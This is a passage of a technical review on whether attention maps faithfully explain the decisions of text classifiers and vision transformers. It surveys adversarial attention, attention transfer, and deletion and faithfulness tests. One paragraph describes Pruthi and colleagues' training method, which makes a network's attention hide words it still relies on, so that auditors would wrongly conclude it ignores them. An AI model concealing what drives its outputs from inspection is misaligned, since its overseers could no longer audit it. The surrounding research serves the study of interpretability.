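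Low correlations might also arise because long texts contain many unimportant words, whose importance ranking is close to random. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this weakness in their measure. But the same noise should have affected the comparison between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and on nearly every dataset those two agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

For the other property, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and altered only the weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times at random, and often the prediction hardly moved, even when one word had originally held a large weight. Then they searched for adversarial weights $\alpha'$, as different as possible from the original weights $\alpha$, that left the prediction $\hat{y}$ almost unchanged:

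$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha'), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the distance between two sets of weights and cannot exceed 0.69. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the summed difference between two sets of class probabilities. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.01 for classification, the search often found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the network's output was 0.01 (strongly negative) with both.

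One exception was the task of recognising from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient had diabetes. Altering the weights did change the prediction for patients whom the network labelled diabetic. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words determine the diagnosis in such records, so moving attention away from them removes the evidence. How far attention weights can vary without changing the prediction thus depends partly on how much redundant evidence the input contains.

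### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding standard. They tested only whether attention correctly ranks the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, not of the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted label changed.

For networks that weighted whole sentences, they compared removing the sentence with the highest weight to removing a random one. In 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, only removing the top sentence changed the label. It was much rarer for only the random removal to change it, so the weights carried some information about importance. In 84% to 90% of texts, however, neither removal changed the label, although the texts typically had ten or fewer sentences.

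Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of weight until the label changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. Attention usually beat a random order, but ranking the items by the gradient of the prediction with respect to each weight worked better. In every network with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Ranking by the product of the gradient and the weight, which Chefer's group later used in its transformer maps, often did slightly better still.

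The encoder again made a large difference. Labels changed after fewer removals when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence for a label over many positions, so no short list of highlighted words could explain the decision.

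### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but made two objections to the adversarial search. First, attention weights are not free parameters, because the network computes them with components trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those components by inventing new weights for each text separately, and had not shown a network that would produce such weights. Second, a prediction can have more than one explanation, as when a film review contains several damning passages.

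They also pointed out that the task was easy. A two-class prediction is determined by a single number, and the contributions of the 179 words in an average IMDb review can add up to that number in many ways. The outputs of an image classifier with 1,000 classes constrain its attention weights much more tightly, so the size of the effect in these text experiments is a poor guide to its size in vision.

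Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They first retrained each classifier with the same attention weight on every word. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. On two sets of news texts it fell by less than 0.01. They concluded that these news tasks could not settle the question, because attention was not needed there. But retraining without attention shows only that the task can be solved some other way, and the original network may still have depended on its weights.

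Next, they trained the same network eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary without an adversary. On texts without a diabetes diagnosis, the weights differed considerably between runs, which makes the adversarial differences there less striking. On short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights were surprisingly stable.

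To meet their own objection about free parameters, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained a complete adversarial network. It learned to reproduce the original network's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here *a* is the adversary, *b* is the original, and KL is another measure of distance between sets of weights. A larger $\lambda$ rewards greater distance. On IMDb, with $\lambda$ = 0.001, the adversary reached an average JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum, and still had an F1 score of 0.905. So a real network can produce very different weights and classify equally well. But for a given difference in attention, its predictions differed more from the original's than in the search by Jain and Wallace, whose method had exaggerated how much attention can change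 without affecting predictions.

The remaining test asked whether the weights are useful outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple model that looks at each word separately, and imposed weights from various sources on it. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
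| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned for itself. On IMDb the adversary's weights were worse than no weighting at all, even though the adversary itself classified the reviews well. Its recurrent encoder had probably carried the evidence to whichever words were going to receive the weight, and a model without such an encoder could not recover it. (On anaemia the adversary's weights did as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter put this down partly to their being closer to the originals, but the gap in JSD, 0.58 against just over 0.61, is small.)

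These scores are good evidence that learned attention is not arbitrary and that it tends to fall on words that are informative about the label. The simple model cannot show whether the recurrent network relied on those words for a particular review. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can still serve as a plausible explanation, but that the existence of working adversaries should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction.

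### Why use attention at all?

By 2020 the argument had shifted to what attention was for. Bastings and Filippova prefer attribution methods partly because researchers in these experiments had judged attention by comparing it with gradients. If gradients are good enough to be the standard, they ask, why not show people the gradients? Computing them takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

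This is persuasive as practical advice to a developer, but it does not show that gradients are right. Jain and Wallace explicitly declined to treat them as ground truth, and Bastings and Filippova concede that some attribution methods give unreliable results. Serrano and Smith provide better evidence for Bastings and Filippova's position. They judged both rankings by their effect on the label and found that the gradient ranking usually did better.

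Bastings and Filippova also describe a training method by Pruthi and colleagues that is more troubling than any of the adversaries above. It lowers the attention on a chosen set of "impermissible" words while the network demonstrably goes on using them. An adversarial network with unusual weights might have reached the same labels in a different way, in which case its map could be faithful to how it did so. That explanation doesn't work for Pruthi's networks, because their maps omit words that are known to matter. Anyone who inspected the attention to check whether a classifier ignored those words would wrongly conclude that it did.

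Another complaint was that the debate had focused on an unsuitable task. According to Bastings and Filippova's summary, Vashishth and colleagues found that random attention weights barely affect text classification, whereas uniform weights make machine translation much worse. Findings from a task that hardly needs attention may not apply to one that does, so it is important to know how much attention contributes to image classification.

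### Image classifiers without learned attention

Image classifiers can do well without attention weights. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021) replaced self-attention with average pooling in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*. Each token receives the average of the tokens in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, minus its own value, and this step has no learned parameters. Their network, PoolFormer, classified 82.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 81.8% for DeiT-B, a carefully trained vision transformer with about 50% more parameters.

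Yu, Si and colleagues (2022), in *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision*, went further. In one design they removed the mixing step altogether. In another they mixed the tokens of the later stages with a matrix of random softmax weights that they never trained. The accuracies below are for the smallest and largest networks of each kind:

| Mixing step | 12 million parameters | 73 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
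| None | 74.6% | 80.4% |
| Fixed random weights | 76.6% | 81.4% |
| Average pooling | 78.0% | 82.6% |

The random weights are the same for every photograph, so a heatmap of them would always show the same meaningless pattern. The network still classifies four in five images correctly.

These experiments do not show that attention does nothing. All these networks shrink the image in four stages with small convolutions, which combine neighbouring locations even when the mixing step is missing. The highest accuracy in the 2022 experiments, 85.5%, came from a network with convolutions in its first two stages and ordinary self-attention in the last two, though part of that gain came from the convolutions.

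Attention in standard vision transformers is also more diffuse than the famous heatmaps suggest. *Scratching Visual Transformer's Back with Uniform Attention* (2022) measured the entropy of the weights, which is highest when all tokens have equal weight. Excluding the class token and the last layer, it found average entropies as high as 4.4, equivalent to an even spread over about 81 tokens. The maximum for 197 tokens is 5.3. Replacing one head in every layer with uniform weights and retraining raised a small transformer's accuracy from 79.9% to 80.1%, so at least one head per layer can work without favoring any tokens.

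These experiments show what image classification requires, but because they all train a new network, they don't show what an existing transformer does with its attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform baseline has the same limitation. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) instead intervened on trained transformers, blocking all attention between patches in some layers while still letting patches and the class token exchange information. Blocking it in the last layers had little effect on accuracy, but blocking it in the first layers caused a large drop. These networks therefore depended most on exchange between patches in layers long before the one whose map people usually draw.

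### Attention copied from another network

The strongest evidence that attention patterns matter in vision comes from transferring them from one model to another. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) started with a "teacher", a large transformer that had learned to reconstruct hidden patches of photographs without labels. They then trained a "student", a second transformer that began with random parameters, to classify ImageNet images.

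In Attention Copy, the student uses the teacher's attention weights for every image, in all layers and heads, instead of computing its own. It learns only the rest of the network, including the value vectors. In Attention Distillation, the student computes its own weights, but training penalises differences from the teacher's.

| Training method | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch, no teacher | 83.0% |
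| Attention Copy | 85.1% |
| Attention Distillation | 85.7% |
| Continue training the teacher itself | 85.7% |

Copied attention alone recovered 2.1 of the 2.7 points gained from pretraining, and distilled attention recovered all of them. With an untrained network as the teacher, Attention Copy reached only 72.7%, far below training from scratch, so the content of the patterns was essential. This result contrasts with that of Yu's group for fixed random weights, probably because a plain transformer has no convolutions between its layers to make up for bad mixing.

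So attention matters to performance, at least in this kind of network, but the map still need not explain a decision. Li's group also used the ImageNet teacher to supply attention maps to Attention Copy students that classified plants and animals from the iNaturalist collections. Given the same photograph, an ImageNet student and an iNaturalist student have identical attention maps in every layer, although they choose from different lists of classes. The frozen transformer with a new classifier had the same problem, but here the two networks have also learned different features.

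The patterns did carry a little information about the task. When Li and colleagues copied attention from a teacher already trained to classify ImageNet, the student reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for a teacher without that training. But most of the benefit came from weights the teacher had learned before it was trained to classify.

*Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with 20 teachers from 11 model families. Seven families helped the student. The other four (CLIP, BEiTv2, and DINOv2 with and without registers) made it up to 5.1 percentage points worse than a student trained from scratch. The difference between the two groups remained after training for 100 rounds instead of 20.

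The cause was a mismatch in architecture. DINOv2, for instance, multiplies the output of each layer by a learned scale, which the standard student lacks. When Qin and colleagues added the missing components to the student, with random starting values, all four families became helpful. The components gave no benefit without the teacher's attention. An attention pattern therefore has no fixed meaning, since the same weights can help or harm depending on how the rest of the network uses them. Qin's group also scored the teachers' maps by how well they located objects, but the scores did not predict which teachers' attention the student could use.

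A third study, *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026), distilled one teacher's attention into three small students that differed only in their random starting points. The students' attention maps were almost indistinguishable from the teacher's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Yet their accuracy ranged from 82.5% to 88.0%, because an automatic rule stopped their training at different times. So on at least 5.5% of the test images, one student was right where another was wrong, despite nearly identical attention throughout the network. However, the small remaining differences were concentrated in the class token's rows in the deepest layers. Those are the rows people draw, so the visible maps may have differed more than the average suggests.

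Ponnock mainly studied robustness, the share of its accuracy that a model keeps on unusual images such as sketches. Li's group had found that distilled students did somewhat worse on such images than the retrained teacher. In Ponnock's experiments, most of that gap disappeared when the students completed their training, although their attention patterns had hardly changed since the early rounds. Forcing the patterns to become more varied had no detectable effect on robustness, but with only three students per setting, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few percentage points. Ponnock treats this as a question about model quality, separate from whether a map explains a prediction.

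### Moving the map towards human gaze

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) is the nearest counterpart in vision to Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial network, though its purpose was not adversarial. It retrained only the self-attention layers of a standard vision transformer so that the model's attention rollout maps would resemble records of where people look in photographs. A control network was trained on the same records matched to the wrong photographs.

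The retrained network's maps agreed better with human gaze than those of the original or the control on all five measures. The original network slightly favoured large objects, and retraining made it favour small ones, as people do. Accuracy stayed the same on ImageNet, on artificially corrupted photographs and on a set of objects in unusual settings. Applying the same procedure to a convolutional network, with Grad-CAM maps in place of rollout, worsened agreement with human gaze and reduced accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%.

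Knights presents the transformer result as a gain in interpretability, arguing that people can now understand the maps in terms of human psychology. But it is a gain in plausibility only, since training rewarded maps for resembling human gaze, and the study did not test faithfulness by checking whether the newly highlighted regions had more influence on the label. If anything, the unchanged accuracy is a reason for caution, because it suggests that a developer can make a transformer's maps more convincing without much altering how it classifies. However, the changes were modest, with the average entropy of the maps falling from 15.42 to 15.38 bits, against 14.99 for human gaze. Equal accuracy over a whole test set also does not guarantee the same label for each photograph.

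## Experiments that hide the highlighted parts of the image

A researcher can test whether a highlighted region influenced the label by hiding that region and running the network again. If the region contributed to the label "cat", the network's score for "cat" should drop.

### When hiding the brightest region helps

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, applied this check to the top of the map alone. For each input *x*, they took the item $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, removed it, and measured the change in the network's confidence in its original answer $\hat{y}$:

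$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If $\Delta C$ is positive, confidence fell, so the item had supported the answer. A violation occurs when $\Delta C$ and the score have opposite signs. Attention weights are always positive, so a violation by a raw attention map means that hiding the map's brightest region made the network more confident.

The image experiments used visual question answering, in which a network receives a photograph and a question about it. This task is close to image classification because the network picks its answer from a fixed list. Liu's group removed items in three ways (leaving them out, blocking attention to them or replacing them with a blank) and averaged the results. The table gives the share of inputs with a violation on two text datasets and one visual question answering dataset, VQA 2.0.

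| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × size of its gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of its gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The two middle rows each correct a different fault of the raw weights. In a network with a single attention head, multiplying by the sign doesn't change which item ranks highest, only whether the map shows it as evidence for or against the answer. Multiplying by the size can change which item ranks highest. Either correction alone removes a good part of the violations, and both together remove most.

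On two of the question-answering networks, raw attention had violations on about 40% of inputs but still scored well on two common measures of faithfulness. Those measures average over many regions, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the regions just below the top usually did support the answer, which hid the error at the top. In a separate experiment on text, violations became more frequent as the group added layers.

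### Attention heatmaps on tissue slides

The classifiers that pathologists use on tissue slides show how such a violation arises. A scanned slide is too large for a network to process whole, so the software cuts it into patches and computes a feature vector $h_k$ for each. An attention layer then gives each patch a weight $a_k$, with the weights summing to one, and uses these weights to average the vectors into a single vector for the slide. Researchers call this multiple instance learning, because only the slide has a label, not the individual patches. The heatmap shows each patch's weight at its position on the slide.

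If the final layer is linear, the slide's score has the same form as in the one-layer model of Lopardo's group, $S = \sum_k a_k c_k$, where $c_k$ is the score for "tumour" that patch *k* would receive on its own. If someone leaves out patch *k* and the remaining weights rescale to sum to one, a little algebra gives the fall in the score:

$$S - S_{\text{without } k} = \frac{a_k}{1 - a_k}\,(c_k - S)$$

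When a patch is left out and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the slide's score falls only if the patch's own score is higher than the slide's. For example, three patches with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and tumour scores of 0.5, 3 and −1 give a slide score of 1.1. Leaving out the first and brightest patch raises the slide's score to 2.0, while leaving out the second lowers it to 0.29. A pathologist who assumed the brightest patch was the tumour would be looking at tissue that lowered the slide's tumour score.

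Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, state that the attention maps of most such models do not faithfully capture how the models' predictions are produced. They give this as their reason for building an alternative, ProtoMIL, which classified two sets of pathology slides about as well as the leading models. The formula supports their claim in principle but doesn't show how often the maps of trained models are unfaithful. It also suggests a simple improvement for models with a linear final layer: plotting the products $a_k c_k$ instead of the weights.

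One advantage of using slides for this kind of test is that an experimenter can leave out a patch without replacing it, because the model can average any number of patches. Removing part of an ordinary photograph leaves a gap that has to be filled with something.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Hiding one region tests only the top of a map. The deletion test uses the whole ranking:

1. Rank the pixels or patches from brightest to darkest on the heatmap.
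2. Hide the brightest few percent, for example by painting them black, and record the probability of the class that the network originally predicted.
3. Hide the next few percent as well, and continue until nothing is left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of the image hidden, and compute the area under the curve.

In symbols, the score is $\int_0^1 P(c \mid x \text{ without its top fraction } f)\,df$. A good map puts the evidence for the class first, so the probability drops early and the area is small. Here is an invented example with five points:

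| Share of the image hidden | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The area consists of four strips, each 0.25 wide, and each strip's height is the average of its two ends. For the first row, the area is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.30.

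The insertion test instead starts with everything hidden and reveals the brightest parts first, so a larger area is better. If the probabilities were 0.10, 0.60, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the area would be 0.69.

Neither area means much by itself. Some networks keep the same prediction until most of the image is removed, so every map of such a network gets a poor deletion score. A map's score should therefore be compared with the score for a random order on the same network. Both tests also use only the order of the regions, so a map with one bright spot gets the same score as a nearly uniform map with the same ranking.

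Ayyar and colleagues ran both tests on their filtered attention maps and several competing methods, using a base-size vision transformer that sorts photographs of Mexican buildings into four classes with 90% accuracy.

| Map | Depends on the class | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | No | 0.345 | 0.848 |
| Filtered attention | No | 0.323 | 0.867 |
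| Gradient-weighted rollout | Yes | 0.296 | 0.861 |
| Filtered attention with gradients | Yes | 0.282 | 0.878 |
| AttnLRP | Yes | 0.315 | 0.552 |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 0.414 | 0.820 |

Like the first method by Chefer's group, AttnLRP passes the class score back through the whole network using rules designed for transformers. Filtered attention did better than rollout, and adding gradients improved both. But on the deletion test, filtered attention improved on rollout by only 0.022, while the scores of individual images have a standard deviation of about 0.17.

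On SALICON, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects, the tests hardly distinguished the methods. All seven methods that Ayyar's group compared had deletion scores between 0.312 and 0.325.

The group also used a sharper measure. It repeats the deletion test with the darkest regions first and subtracts the brightest-first area from the darkest-first area, so a random map scores about zero. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the random map scored 0.02, filtered attention 8.05, filtered attention with gradients 8.33 and AttnLRP 8.69. (Values above 1 imply that the curves track the network's raw class scores and not probabilities.)

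As a second baseline, Ayyar and colleagues used the same blurred spot in the middle of the frame for every photograph. It scored 1.26, far above random, because photographers tend to put the subject in the centre. Beating a random map is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness on photographs. The attention maps also beat the central spot by a wide margin, which is stronger evidence.

### Silicon wafers

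Central placement is less of a problem in factory inspection, where defects can occur anywhere. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested heatmaps on wafer maps, which are 64 × 64 grids showing which chips on a silicon wafer passed or failed. The task is to recognise the pattern of failures, such as a ring, a scratch or a central cluster. They hid pixels by setting them to zero, the value already used for the background outside the wafer.

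The group trained four networks and chose the heatmap method that best suited each one's design. It used attention rollout for ViT-Tiny, a plain vision transformer with a class token, and Grad-CAM for the other three. Two of those are convolutional, and the third, Swin-Tiny, is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows and shrinks the image in stages. The deletion scores below come from one training run of each network.

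| Network and map | Map's own order | Random order | RISE | Map's own order, pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | – | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

When the hidden parts were filled with zeros, rollout did much better than a random order, but Grad-CAM on the two convolutional networks did no better than random. Its maps for these networks put nearly the same blob in the same corner of every wafer. Rollout also did better than Grad-CAM when both were applied to the same network, ViT-Tiny. Averaged over three training runs, rollout scored 0.211, last-layer attention 0.367 and Grad-CAM 0.492 (lower is better).

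ViT-Tiny was also the least accurate of the four networks, and a weak classifier's output might depend on a few obvious pixels that any map would highlight. Jia and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 140 wafers that all four networks had classified correctly, and the ranking stayed the same.

They explain the result by how closely each map follows the network's own computation. Rollout uses the matrices that moved information to the class token, while Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients. RISE doesn't fit this explanation well, because it uses nothing from inside the network and its map still beat all the others. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times, records the network's confidence each time, and averages the masks weighted by that confidence. RISE does have an advantage in this deletion test, since both hide pixels by setting them to zero. Even so,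 it found pixels that mattered to ViT-Tiny and that rollout had ranked too low.

The ResNet-18 in this study contains modules that weight locations much as an attention gate does. But the deletion test used the network's Grad-CAM maps, not these location weights, so the poor score is not evidence against attention gates.

The audit also measured stability by comparing each wafer's map with the maps of slightly rotated, shifted or noisy copies. DenseNet-121 had a higher average similarity than ViT-Tiny (0.891 against 0.845), although its maps ranked pixels no better than chance. The measure compares the map of a rotated wafer with the original map without rotating it back, so a map that correctly moved with the defect would score lower than one that didn't depend on the image's details.

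### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 explanation methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Attention rollout could be used on only one of the transformers, a base-size ViT. The other six, like many current vision transformers, have no class token, so they lack the row of weights that the usual attention map is read from.

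On the ViT, rollout was the most stable of the 13 methods under small changes to the image, largely because its maps were nearly flat. Its brightest pixel fell inside the box around the object in only 64% of photographs, compared with 61% for a random point and 93% for Grad-CAM.

A network may not rely on the object itself to classify an image, so the study also included two measures of faithfulness. One, faithfulness correlation, involves altering 224 pixels at a time, 20 times per image, to test whether the output changes more when the heatmap gives those pixels high values. Every method's average score on every network lay between −0.072 and +0.085, while scores for single images varied by about 0.23 either way. The methods did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.57), but this does not show that they are equally faithful, because the 224 pixels make up less than half a percent of the image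 and altering them may barely affect the output. Nishankar and colleagues used the default number of pixels and fewer repetitions than usual, and they limit their conclusion to these settings.

The other measure hides twice as many pixels at each step. Rollout had the lowest score of the 13 methods on the ViT, −0.120, and RISE had the highest, 0.089. Even the highest score is close to zero. In an analysis that excluded rollout, the differences between methods narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. These results are at most a hint that rollout is less faithful than the other methods.

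A method's success on one network is a poor predictor of its success on another. Rankings of the methods by how well they located objects had an average correlation of only 0.35 between networks. Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell inside the box around the object in 98% of photographs on the convolutional network, but in 55% on a transformer that uses linear attention, a form that requires less computation.

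### What to put in the hole

A network trained on whole photographs has had no training on images with parts blacked out. If its confidence drops sharply when a region is hidden, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar black patch. If the patch alone is enough, confidence will fall steeply whatever order the regions are hidden in, and good maps will look no better than random ones.

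Poolpol and colleagues tested this on their breast MRI classifier by repeating the deletion test with four ways of hiding a patch. Three replaced the patch's pixels with a value far darker than anything in the scans, the darkest value in that scan, or a value far brighter than anything in the scans. The fourth, attention masking, left the pixels unchanged but stopped the transformer's other tokens from receiving anything from the patch.

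| Order | Far too dark | Scan's own minimum | Far too bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

In the first column, the damage outweighs every other effect. The four scores lie within 0.012 of each other, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the same HiResCAM maps beat random by almost 0.1. An experimenter who tried only the dark fill could have concluded that none of these maps had much to do with the prediction.

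Attention masking is the nearest equivalent to leaving a patch out of a tissue slide, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled of the four methods. It works only for transformers, so it cannot be used to compare them with convolutional networks. The favourable scores for last-layer attention (0.407) and rollout (0.413) come from this method, and the group did not report results for either with the other three.

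The result on the wafers reversed when Jia's group blurred the selected pixels instead of setting them to zero. Rollout's score went from 0.221 to 0.693, and ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM took first place. Jia and colleagues argue that zeros are the right choice for this kind of data. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so a compact cluster of failed chips may remain visible, and a map that pinpoints the cluster gains the least from the test. The argument is reasonable for wafers, but it depends on having a natural value for a "missing" pixel, which photographs lack.

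The same group then tested colour photographs of manufactured products, using networks that were pretrained on ImageNet and only had to decide whether an item was defective. Rollout was the worst of the four maps designed for each network, at 0.770, and Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 was the best, at 0.413. RISE, which had done very well on the wafers, scored between 0.656 and 0.938. Its score on the transformer rose from 0.656 to 0.989 when the group made its masks finer, although the second figure comes from only 50 images.

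Jia and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have left the transformer's attention poorly matched to the new task. The test itself may also be misleading. It used only defective items, and a blank patch on a metal nut may look like a defect. The network could then stay confident that the item was defective even after the real flaw was covered.

### Telling maps from noise

In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024), Wu, Kang and colleagues raised a different objection, to hiding regions cumulatively. In one of their examples, a photograph of a linnet, hiding the top 30% of pixels reduced the network's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by a map from Chefer's group, a raw attention map or random scores. Confidence was then close to zero, so the ranking of the remaining 70% had almost no effect on the result.

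Across three image collections and three transformers, the usual measures sometimes ranked random scores above published methods, including the first method from Chefer's group. The measures also contradicted each other. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank, came first on the three measures that hide the highest-scoring pixels first but last on the one that hides the lowest-scoring pixels first.

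Wu's group proposed the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo, as a complement. It divides the pixels into groups by brightness, usually ten, and hides each group separately, replacing it with the image's average value. Let $s_i$ be the total brightness of group *i* on the heatmap and $d_i$ the confidence lost when that group alone is hidden. With the groups in order from brightest to darkest,

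$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \epsilon_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}$$

where $\epsilon_{ij}$ is +1 if hiding the brighter group costs at least as much confidence as hiding the darker one, and −1 if it costs less. Suppose three groups have brightnesses of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and hiding them costs 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10. The first group beats both others, as it should, which earns 0.3 and 0.5. The second group loses to the third, which costs 0.2. The coefficient is (0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2) / 1.0 = 0.6. A perfect map scores 1, and random scores average about zero.

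On ImageNet, last-layer attention scored 0.184 and rollout 0.245. Multiplying the last layer's attention weights by their gradients gave 0.378, and doing so in all layers, which is the second method of Chefer's group, gave 0.456. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, which use no attention weights, did worse than all of these, scoring 0.165 and 0.114.

SaCo also has weaknesses. Filling the hidden parts with the average value still creates an unnatural image. Hiding one group at a time can also miss evidence that has a backup elsewhere in the image. If either of a cat's ears is enough for the label and the two ears fall into different groups, hiding either group changes nothing, so both ears appear unimportant. Scores also depend on the number of groups. Last-layer attention scored 0.320 with 5 groups and 0.141 with 20. With 20 groups, the leading method scored barely higher than a method whose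 score it had nearly doubled with 5 groups.

In other studies, the deletion test clearly separated maps from random orders, both on the wafers with zeros as the fill and on the breast scans with attention masking. These findings do not support the stronger reading of Wu's results, that cumulative tests cannot detect noise. Whether the deletion test fails seems to depend on the fill and the network.

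### Robust maps under the name of faithful ones

Researchers have also tried to make the maps faithful by changing the network. In 2024, Hu and colleagues presented "Faithful Vision Transformers", which add random noise to the image, remove it with a separate image-generating model, and then classify the result. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues repeated the work and examined its proofs in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025).

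Hu's definition requires the most highlighted regions and the predicted probabilities to stay largely the same when the image changes slightly. Kurek and colleagues object that this describes robustness, and would rather call the result a robust transformer. Their objection is sound, since a map that highlighted the centre of every image would satisfy the condition on highlighted regions. They also found a counterexample to one of the theorems, could not verify another as stated, and supplied revised versions of both.

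The replication largely reproduced the original results. The group made tiny changes to photographs to mislead the network, then compared the maps with the outlines of the objects. The added step raised the share of correctly marked pixels from 73% to 77% for the first method of Chefer's group. For raw attention, it raised the share from 64% to 67% on one transformer but lowered it from 66% to 60% on another. Most of the comparison methods scored lower than Hu's group had reported, possibly because the replicators had access only to an older version of the code. The added step made some methods more than ten times slower.

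In a separate test, Kurek's group hid regions of 4,000 photographs in order of each region's score and found the same ranking of methods as the original study. Unlike agreement with the outlines, this result is evidence about faithfulness.

### Where the studies agree

The main results for attention maps can be compared only within rows, because each row comes from a different network, dataset and fill.

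| Study and test | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient-weighted attention | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poolpol and colleagues, breast MRI, deletion | 0.407 | 0.413 | 0.336 to 0.447 | 0.512 |
| Jia and colleagues, wafers, deletion | 0.367 | 0.211 | – | 0.480 |
| Jia and colleagues, products, deletion | 0.857 | 0.770 | – | – |
| Ayyar and colleagues, buildings, deletion | – | 0.345 | 0.282 to 0.296 | – |
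| Wu and colleagues, ImageNet, SaCo (higher is better) | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.456 | about 0 |

Attention maps carry some information about what the network used. In tests that hide parts of the image, ordering the parts by attention works better than ordering them at random. This holds for breast scans, wafers and photographs, in tests that differ in how they fill the hidden parts and how they count the results. The advantage is often modest, and on the wafers nobody has shown that it holds with a different fill.

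The benefit of gradients has the broadest support, appearing in Liu's violation test, SaCo and Ayyar's deletion scores, as expected from the arithmetic of value vectors. In the breast MRI study, however, only one of the gradient-weighted attention methods clearly beat plain last-layer attention, and that method's advantage disappeared when Poolpol's group averaged its maps over the classes (0.409, against 0.413 for ordinary rollout). Much of the gain seems to come from specifying the class, as with Grad-CAM.

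Attention did better than Grad-CAM on the wafers, on the buildings and under SaCo, but worse on the breast scans. The studies differed in the layer Grad-CAM used, the fill and how the network was trained, so their results don't support a general ranking. Combining attention across layers helped in three of the four comparisons with last-layer weights and made no real difference on the breast scans.

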